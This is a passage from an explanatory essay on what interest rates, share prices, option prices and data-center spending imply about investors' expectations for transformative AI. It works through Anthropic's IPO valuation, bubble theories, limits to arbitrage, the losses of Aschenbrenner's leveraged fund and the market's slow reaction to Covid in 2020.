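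Damodaran's best case for 2036 is revenue of $1.5 trillion, and his worst is $200 billion. With the same margin, taxes and price-earnings ratio, Anthropic would be worth about $2.5 trillion today in the best case and about $330 billion in the worst. If those were the only two possibilities, someone buying at a valuation of $1.75 trillion would need to think the best case had about a two-in-three chance.

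In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) objects to this kind of calculation, arguing that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody can forecast the distant cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. The table supports him, since its largest figure is almost three times its smallest even though none of the assumptions is extreme. His argument is stronger against estimates of what Anthropic is really worth than against calculations of what its buyers have to believe.

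### Share counts and the chance of failure

FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) puts Anthropic's value after the first day of trading at $1.28 trillion. The $1.75 trillion figure is probably higher because it includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. Their holders will be entitled to part of the profits, so the larger figure is the better starting point. If Anthropic also issues 2% more shares every year, total profit in 2036 has to be 22% higher, at $277 billion.

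The required profit is also an average across Anthropic's possible futures. If investors think the company has a 50% chance of being worthless by 2036, its profit must reach $454 billion, or 0.9% of US output, in the futures where it succeeds.

The implied growth is still modest when several companies are counted together. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion in November, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). On the same assumptions, these two and Anthropic would need combined profits of about $860 billion in 2036, or 1.8% of US output. Some of those profits would come from abroad, and some would come at the expense of other companies' profits. Even if they were all new US output, the profits alone would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

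### The whole stock market

Wachter and Wachter worked backward from the price of the S&P 500 to the dividend growth it implies. In May 2026 the index cost about 94 times its annual dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They added a real interest rate of 2.7% to an equity premium of 5% and rounded the total to get a required real return of 8%. The constant-growth formula subtracts the dividend yield from the required return, so dividends would have to grow forever at about 7% a year after inflation to justify the price.

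No ordinary economy could sustain that growth rate, but the result depends on the assumed equity premium. If investors expect a return of only 7% a year, as the Philadelphia Fed's panel forecasts, or about 5% after inflation, the implied growth rate is 4%. Companies also use profits to buy back shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share without growth in total profits. High share prices may therefore mean that investors expect rapid growth, or that they will accept lower returns.

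### What the spending on data centers assumes

The companies building data centers are also betting their own money on growth. The table shows Wachter and Wachter's figures for capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
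| Compared with US output | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of output in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much more productive AI must become to justify this spending. In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last purchase only just covers its cost, and if productivity rises by a factor of m, it wants m times as much equipment. AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter needs replacing each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned four times that, or $620 billion.

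Suppose that productivity jumps just before 2024. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of the old equipment and buy enough to reach the new target. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. As a multiple of the original $620 billion, they spend

0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m = 1.75m − 0.75

Actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the original stock. Solving for m gives 2.7.

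Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) describes the spending as a bet that productivity in the AI sector will roughly triple within a few years. The sector made up about 3% of the economy before the boom. Its annual output would rise from about $870 billion to $2.3 trillion, and total US output would be about 5% higher by 2030 than without AI. That would add about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, the same as the gap between the rapid scenario and the overall forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists. The companies are therefore spending as if something like the economists' rapid scenario were the likely one.

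The paper's larger figures have less evidence behind them, because only the first jump comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. That gives a 25% chance of no further jump, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. One further jump would raise output by about 20% in total, and two would raise it by 58%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

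The estimate of 2.7 is fairly robust to changes in the inputs. None of the companies has given formal guidance for 2027, but if spending stayed at its 2026 level, m would be 2.4. If equipment lasted three years instead of four, m would be 3.0. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) estimates that more than half of this year's spending replaces obsolete hardware and adds no capacity, which is a reason to worry about equipment life.

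A more serious doubt is whether the managers' judgment is sound. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending might be a bubble. If the winner takes most of the market, each company may also invest as if it will win. The required factor, calculated separately for each company, ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These companies compete for many of the same customers, so their managers probably can't all be right.

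The spending also provides little independent support for Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, or thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI. If demand for AI disappoints, Anthropic's investors and its suppliers will both have overestimated it.

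### Rational boom or bubble?

New technologies have often brought a surge in share prices followed by a crash. In 2009 the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained how this can happen even if investors are rational throughout.

At first nobody knows how productive the technology will be, and this uncertainty raises share prices. It did so in the earlier example, where investors who discounted dividends at 8% and saw equal chances of 2% and 6% growth valued shares at 33.3 times their dividends. The discount rate can stay low at this stage because the technology is a small part of the economy, so its failure would hurt few people.

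If the technology does well, the rest of the economy adopts it. Its failure would then make everyone poorer, so investors demand a higher return for the risk. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 10% in the example cuts the price to 18.8 times dividends, a fall of 44%, although expected growth hasn't changed. Other shares can fall too, because the risk now affects the whole economy.

In the bubble account, investors pay more than any plausible profits could justify because they expect to sell to someone else for even more. The clearest evidence comes from cases where no forecast could justify the price. In March 2000, 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public. Palm closed its first day at $95 a share and 3Com at $82. Each 3Com share entitled its owner to about one and a half Palm shares, so investors could have got more of Palm for less money by buying 3Com.

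Both accounts predict a crash, so a crash alone can't show which is right. But if Pástor and Veronesi are right, AI shares should increasingly move with the whole market as businesses adopt AI, and prices should fall because investors demand higher returns. Some events in 2026 fit this. Investors paid less for each dollar of profit even as profits grew quickly, and news about AI companies' finances moved government bond prices. However, the war with Iran and government borrowing also raised interest rates, so AI's growing importance may have had little to do with the fall in valuations.

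Anthropic's valuation has risen less than its revenue. Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). That was about 33 times its annual revenue at the time, compared with 26 times after its flotation. In a bubble, prices usually rise faster than the business grows. But customers may also be spending on AI out of excitement, in which case revenue would fall along with the valuation.

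Profits may be a misleading guide during a building boom. If Microsoft buys $100 billion of chips, the supplier counts the money as revenue immediately, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years. The combined profits of buyers and sellers therefore look higher than they will once building slows.

Official bodies have warned about the danger without saying that AI shares are a bubble. Fortune (2025) reported several warnings from senior central bankers in late 2025. In May 2026 a New York Fed article, *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), said that the largest technology companies had begun to spend more on investment than they earned from operations. The Richmond Fed wrote that AI's returns could justify the risk if the technology succeeds, but that companies could be left with large debts and assets worth less than they cost. By late 2026 private economists were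 divided. Klement and Redwood expected large falls in share prices, while every brokerage in the Reuters survey forecast a rise in 2027.

### Paying for insurance

Both accounts assume that investors buy AI shares to make money. In Chen's model, investors also buy the shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI, so high prices don't necessarily mean high expected profits.

In the earlier example, a sudden breakthrough leaves the typical investor 25% poorer while AI companies' dividends more than triple. Chen sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar is then worth 0.75^(−4) ≈ 3.2 times as much to that investor as usual.

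In Chen's calculation for a 1% annual chance of a breakthrough, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. Repeating the calculation on the assumption that investors value an extra dollar no more than usual after a breakthrough lowers these multiples to 11.8 and 9.7. In this model, expected dividends therefore justify less than half the price of AI shares, and the rest is a premium that investors pay for insurance. Someone who worked backward from the price and ignored this premium would greatly overestimate the profits that investors expect.

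Insurance usually costs more than it pays out, so AI shares should do worse than others until a breakthrough happens. In the model, they return about 5.9% in a year without a breakthrough, compared with 9.7% for other shares. Borri and colleagues found that the shares most exposed to AI have actually done better than the rest. That could still fit the model if investors have become more worried about a breakthrough. Raising its annual chance from 0.5% to 1% lifts the price of AI shares from 15.5 to 26.5 times dividends, a gain of 71%.

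The model requires that ordinary investors cannot buy the assets that would protect them better, such as founders' stakes and other private holdings. Anthropic's IPO should therefore have reduced the premium slightly, because it gave the public a new way to insure itself. The company sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, about 6% of the total number of shares implied by its $1.75 trillion valuation.

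The weakest assumption is that the investors who set share prices expect AI to make them poorer. The workers with the most to lose from AI own few shares, and wealthy investors may expect to gain. If they do, an extra dollar will be worth less to them after a breakthrough, so AI shares should be cheaper than expected profits alone would justify.

### What option prices can add

A share price averages over many possible futures, but option prices can show how likely investors think particular futures are. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a later date. It pays off only if the share's market price ends above the strike, so options with very high strikes are bets on very large rises.

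Suppose the S&P 500 stands at 7,300. A two-year option with a strike of 14,600 costs $40, and one with a strike of 14,700 costs $37. An investor who buys the first and sells the second pays $3 in total. This earns $100 if the index ends above 14,700 and nothing if it ends below 14,600. Leaving interest aside, the investor is paying $3 for a bet that pays $100 if the index doubles, so the market puts the chance at about 3%. In general,

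P(index above K) ≈ [C(K) − C(K + h)] / h

where C(K) is the price of an option with strike K, and h is the gap between the two strikes.

If the index varied as much as usual, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points a year, its chance of doubling in two years would be about 1% or less. A figure of 3% would therefore mean that investors thought a surge was more likely than usual, but not necessarily because of AI, since rapid inflation could also double the index.

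Options with such high strikes rarely trade, so the estimate is imprecise. If each of the two prices could be wrong by $1, the implied chance could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Most options also expire within about two years, so their prices give little information about the 2030s.

The probabilities implied by option prices also depend on how much investors think an extra dollar would be worth to them in each possible future. Suppose they see a 5% chance of an AI-driven surge. If an extra dollar would be worth half as much to them in that future because they would be richer, option prices would imply a chance of only 2.6%. If it would be worth 3.2 times as much, as in Chen's example, option prices would imply a chance of about 14%.

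## Could markets be wrong about transformative AI?

All these estimates of what investors believe, whether based on bond yields, share prices or options, depend on a model of how much an extra dollar is worth in each possible future. This makes it hard to show that a market is wrong. A test of the efficient market hypothesis compares actual prices with correct ones, which can only come from a model. If the two differ, either investors have made a mistake or the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

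In *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*, a September 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Basil Halperin compares US shares, which have historically returned about 7% a year after inflation, with bonds, which have returned about 2%. If investors care only about average returns, everyone who owns bonds is making a mistake. But the gap may be fair payment for risk if investors also dislike losing money in recessions.

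Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real interest rates that either transformative AI is a long way off or the market is badly wrong. But investors might also expect such AI soon and not behave as the Ramsey rule predicts. One possible reason, discussed earlier, is that new products could keep extra money valuable. Halperin ranks this argument among the two or three best objections to his thesis.

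Suppose an observer sees a 30% chance that investors expect transformative AI soon, and a 75% chance that the model is right. If it is right, such investors would have pushed rates up. If it is wrong, or if investors expect nothing unusual, rates will be low. On seeing low rates, the observer should cut the 30% to

0.3 × 0.25 / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7) = about 10%

With a perfectly reliable model, the answer would be zero. Even then, the observer would know only what investors believe, and investors could be mistaken.

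### Why an error could last

Critics of the essay doubted that bond traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. Traders study companies' products and managers because the work can make them money within a year or two, and few have such a reason to study the economy of 2050. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix about share prices pointed out that clients pay fund managers to pick good investments, not to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that the clients can decide whether to spend their money now.

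Defenders of the essay replied that this criticism rejects the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, since the arguments about AI are public. It does, but that doesn't answer the criticism. Prices reflect public information because traders compete to use it, and they may not compete to answer a question if none of them can profit from the answer.

Distant payoffs make the problem worse. Halperin compares this to election betting, where hopeless candidates can have surprisingly good odds four years before a vote. Anyone who bets against them must tie up money for four years to make a small profit. Economists call such obstacles "limits to arbitrage".

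The same obstacle affects bets against bonds. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years and yields 3% costs $41.20. A trader who expects yields to reach 5% borrows the bond, sells it and plans to buy it back for less. Meanwhile, the cash from the sale earns 2% a year. If yields reach 5% within a year, the bond will cost about $24.30 and the trader will make 43% of its original price. If they take ten years to reach 5%, the profit will be only 30%, or 2.7% a year, because a bond gains value as its payment date approaches. Shares would probably earn more over those ten years.

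The trader could also run out of money before yields rose as predicted. If yields fell to 2% in the first year, the bond would cost $56.30, and a trader who had put up $10 as security would have lost all of it.

Investors routinely price distant payments. If they discount dividends at 7% a year and expect them to grow by 2.5% a year, about 65% of a share's value comes from dividends more than ten years away. If markets could not price payments in the 2040s, share prices would be unreliable too.

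Markets may be better at comparing companies than at judging the whole economy, as the economist Paul Samuelson believed. A trader who thinks Nvidia will outsell a rival can learn within a few quarters whether they were right, and success gives them more money to trade with. Traders get almost no feedback on their views about economic growth in the 2040s.

### Winnings that nobody can spend

Some critics go further and argue that nobody can profit from betting on transformative AI. Imagine a machine that pays $100 on the day after such AI arrives. By then its owner would be dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference. Nobody would buy the machine the day before, so nobody would buy it two days before in the hope of reselling it, and so on back to the present.

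On this view, a well-informed investor would just spend more rather than bet on higher interest rates. Even a billionaire can't spend enough to affect world saving, which is more than a quarter of world output. Rates would rise only when tens of millions of people began to save less. Low rates would then reflect the expectations of well-off households and reveal little about those of the best-informed investors.

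The argument works only if rates stay low until transformative AI arrives. A trader can close the bet earlier, as soon as other investors come to share the trader's view. Suppose each year there is a 20% chance that they do, a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives first, and a 70% chance that neither happens. The bet then has a two-in-three chance of paying off while money still matters. If other investors have only a 2% chance of changing their minds each year, that falls to one in six. So the bet looks reasonable if AI improves gradually and in public, but poor if the decisive advance comes as a surprise.

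Many people who expect transformative AI also think money will keep some of its value afterward. They might want to buy land, give to charity or own part of the economy that follows. This gives them a reason to buy AI shares but little reason to bet against bonds, so chipmakers' share prices could reflect their views long before interest rates do.

### How ideas about AI reach prices

Halperin says that very few people in finance were thinking about transformative AI when the essay came out in January 2023, and that the idea has been spreading since. The essay was inspired by an argument with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked as a researcher at OpenAI and started a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner said in an interview that he expected interest rates to rise as bond traders took notice. Investment banks now publish research on data centers and on what AI could do for long-run growth. But Halperin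 said in 2025 that the ten-year growth forecasts of banks and consultancies had hardly changed on average.

Market prices seem to be a more useful guide to AI now than they were before ChatGPT, when few people had studied the question. A price can't reflect an opinion that no trader holds, so low rates in 2021 were weaker evidence than low rates would be today. He thinks the opposite, that prices were most useful before ChatGPT.

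However, a belief can affect prices even if few people hold it. Halperin stresses that prices depend on the "marginal trader", who is undecided between buying and selling, and that people with strong views trade more. He gives the example of Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute, in the 1950s. Alchian guessed that lithium was an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb because a lithium producer's shares had risen more than those of other metal companies. His superiors made him destroy the paper he wrote about it. Halperin warns against reading too much into such anecdotes, and the price of a small mining company's shares is much easier to move than the price of government bonds.

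If a price is a wealth-weighted average of what investors think an asset is worth, investors with a small share of the wealth can barely move bond prices. If investors with 99% of the wealth think a 30-year bond should yield 3%, and the other 1% think it should yield 10%, the bond's price is less than 1% lower than if everyone thought 3%, and its yield is about 0.03 percentage points higher. The US government has roughly $30 trillion of tradable debt, so 1% of it is $300 billion, about 200 times the $1.5 billion or so that Aschenbrenner's fund had in 2025.

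The case for trusting markets is much stronger now than it was in 2023. AI is probably the most discussed subject in finance, and investors who were right about it early have made a lot of money. Fortune (2025) described belief in AGI as one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy. According to Fortune (2026), Jane Street, one of the world's most successful trading firms, invested early in Anthropic and CoreWeave and held a stake in Aschenbrenner's fund. Such firms have very likely heard the arguments for transformative AI.

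Investors who expect transformative AI can bet on next year's demand for chips, memory or electricity and put their profits into a larger bet, without waiting until 2050 to find out whether they are right. This gives chip shares the quick feedback that 30-year bonds lack. But a trader can be right about chip demand every quarter without having any view on whether economic growth will reach 30%, so successful trades like these do little to correct bond prices.

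### How the believers' trades have done

The most direct way to bet on Chow and colleagues' argument was to short long-term inflation-linked bonds. The 30-year real yield has doubled since the end of 2022, so a bond making a single payment after thirty years would have lost about 31% of its value after inflation. Someone who accepted the argument could also have taken out a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage, which is a safer way to bet on rising rates because the lender cannot demand more collateral if rates fall before they rise.

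Both trades made money, but mostly for reasons other than AI, so the profits don't prove that the investors were right about why prices would move. ING strategists attribute only about a fifth of the recent rise in yields to AI.

So far, investors who expected transformative AI have been right to bet on shares rather than interest rates. Chip shares have done far better, with Nvidia's value rising about ninefold between early 2023 and November 2026. Even the S&P 500 gained about 90%, not counting dividends, between the end of 2022 and December 4, 2026.

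Aschenbrenner made that bet on a large scale. He left OpenAI in 2024 and published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AGI could arrive much sooner than most people expected. He then started a fund of the same name with about $225 million from investors. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund borrowed heavily to invest in data-center operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers. The fund reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026, and estimates of its peak size range from more than $20 billion to $45 billion.

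In July 2026 AI shares fell sharply. On July 24 Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that it was a particularly good time to add money, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026). Within days the fund's banks demanded more security for their loans, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

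Investors' returns depended on when they invested. Someone who invested $100 in January had about $539 at the end of June and $188.50 at the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the start of July had $35 at the end of September.

The fund's leverage was reportedly about four to one. If it held $4 of shares for every $1 of its own, a fall of 17% in those shares would cost it two-thirds of its money. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press that "you never go full Kelly". He was referring to the Kelly rule, which gives the size of bet that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For shares, typical growth is approximately

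r + Lm − ½L²σ²

where r is the safe interest rate, L is the value of shares held per dollar of the investor's own money, m is the shares' average return above r, and σ is the standard deviation of their annual returns. Growth is highest when L = m/σ². If AI shares beat safe bonds by 20 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 40 points, the best L is 1.25. At an L of 4, the investor typically loses more than a third of the money each year, despite being right that AI shares will do extremely well. Full Kelly would call for an L of 4 only if m were 64 points a year.

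The episode illustrates the limits to arbitrage, since a fund with a strong belief in AI had to sell just when its manager thought prices were most attractive. The buyer was Citadel, whose flagship fund gained 5.9% in one of its best months in years, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*. So borrowing hurt Situational Awareness more than any error about AI did. But borrowing also produced much of the fund's 439% return, so that return is poor evidence that AI shares had been badly underpriced.

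Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that Aschenbrenner is discussing borrowing again and that the fund kept a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion before the company went public.

These stories suffer from survivorship bias, because people who lost money on similar ideas rarely talk about it. Someone who foresaw in 2011 that AI would be important might well have bought IBM, whose Watson system had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but IBM's shares were lower ten years later. Halperin himself bought shares at about 14 in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that now makes Nvidia's chips, and sold them in the week the market hit bottom in the financial crisis.

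### Early 2020

People who doubt that markets can foresee transformative AI often point to the start of the pandemic. Experts had warned of such an event for decades, and in January 2020 anyone could follow the spread of the new virus day by day. These are the S&P 500's closing levels:

| 2020 | Event | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 | China locks down Wuhan | 3,326 |
| January 30 | World Health Organization declares an international emergency | 3,284 |
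| February 19 | Record high | 3,386 |
| March 11 | World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic | 2,741 |
| March 23 | Low point | 2,237 |
| August 18 | New record high | 3,390 |

The index set a record almost four weeks after Wuhan went into lockdown, then fell 34% in less than five weeks. An investor who took the threat seriously in January had plenty of time to sell.

Investors had paid some attention to the virus. Between January 23 and January 31 the index fell by 3%, about as much as a one-in-ten chance of a 34% fall would justify. Bond investors seem to have worried more. The ten-year US government yield fell from 1.88% on January 2 to 1.51% on January 31, and was still only 1.56% when shares reached their record. The rise in shares during February is hardest to defend, because confirmed cases had reached about 75,000.

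A one-in-ten chance was a defensible estimate in January. The World Health Organization had declared five international emergencies since 2009, including for swine flu, Ebola and Zika, and none had caused a crash. An investor who sold shares each time would have paid for four or five false alarms before being right once. The market's recovery by August also suggests the March prices were too low, so the February record high may have been less of a mistake than it looked in March.

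Investors were slow to price Covid in 2020 even though they had precedents and daily figures, and a correct bet would pay off within weeks. Transformative AI offers none of these advantages, so investors could be slow to price it too. But the Covid error lasted only about a month. If bond investors are making a similar mistake about AI, it has lasted at least since January 2023, through almost four years of intense public attention. Prices moved within days once investors changed their minds in 2020, so low interest rates today would give little assurance about rates a year from now.

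### Do forecasters and bond investors disagree?

Most forecasters who study AI for a living don't disagree with markets about it, as we might expect them to if markets were wrong. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast that growth to 2030 would be only 0.8 percentage points higher under rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast, a difference too small to conflict with bond prices.

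The table shows how much this and other forecasts would raise real rates. The estimates come from the Ramsey rule with γ = 1 for growth forecasts, and from Chow and colleagues' model for forecasts of the chance of explosive growth.

| Forecast | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 14% chance of rapid progress, as economists define its effects | about 0.1 points |
| Certainty of rapid progress, with the same effects | 0.8 points |
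| 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, with growth of 30% or extinction | about 3 points |
| Growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 | about 19 points |

On average, LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040 (third row). If they had meant explosive growth, the model would put the 30-year real rate near 6%, far above the actual 3.3%. But the median expert on the same panel expects growth of only 5% in advanced economies in 2050, even if AI progress is rapid. They seem to expect AI to change life enormously without multiplying economic growth, which is compatible with current yields.

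The last row is Peter McCluskey's median forecast, and it does contradict bond prices. Even growth of 11% a year, the bottom of his range, would put the 30-year real rate at about 9%. Someone who gave his median forecast a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise expected growth of 2.5%, should still expect a rate of nearly 6%. People who hold such views have to believe either that bond investors are badly wrong or that the Ramsey rule fails when growth is very fast.

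They also have to believe that most economists are wrong, which may be a smaller additional assumption than it seems. Bond traders read economists' growth forecasts, and both groups rely on the same historical growth rates. If those rates are a poor guide to an economy transformed by AI, both groups would make the same mistake.
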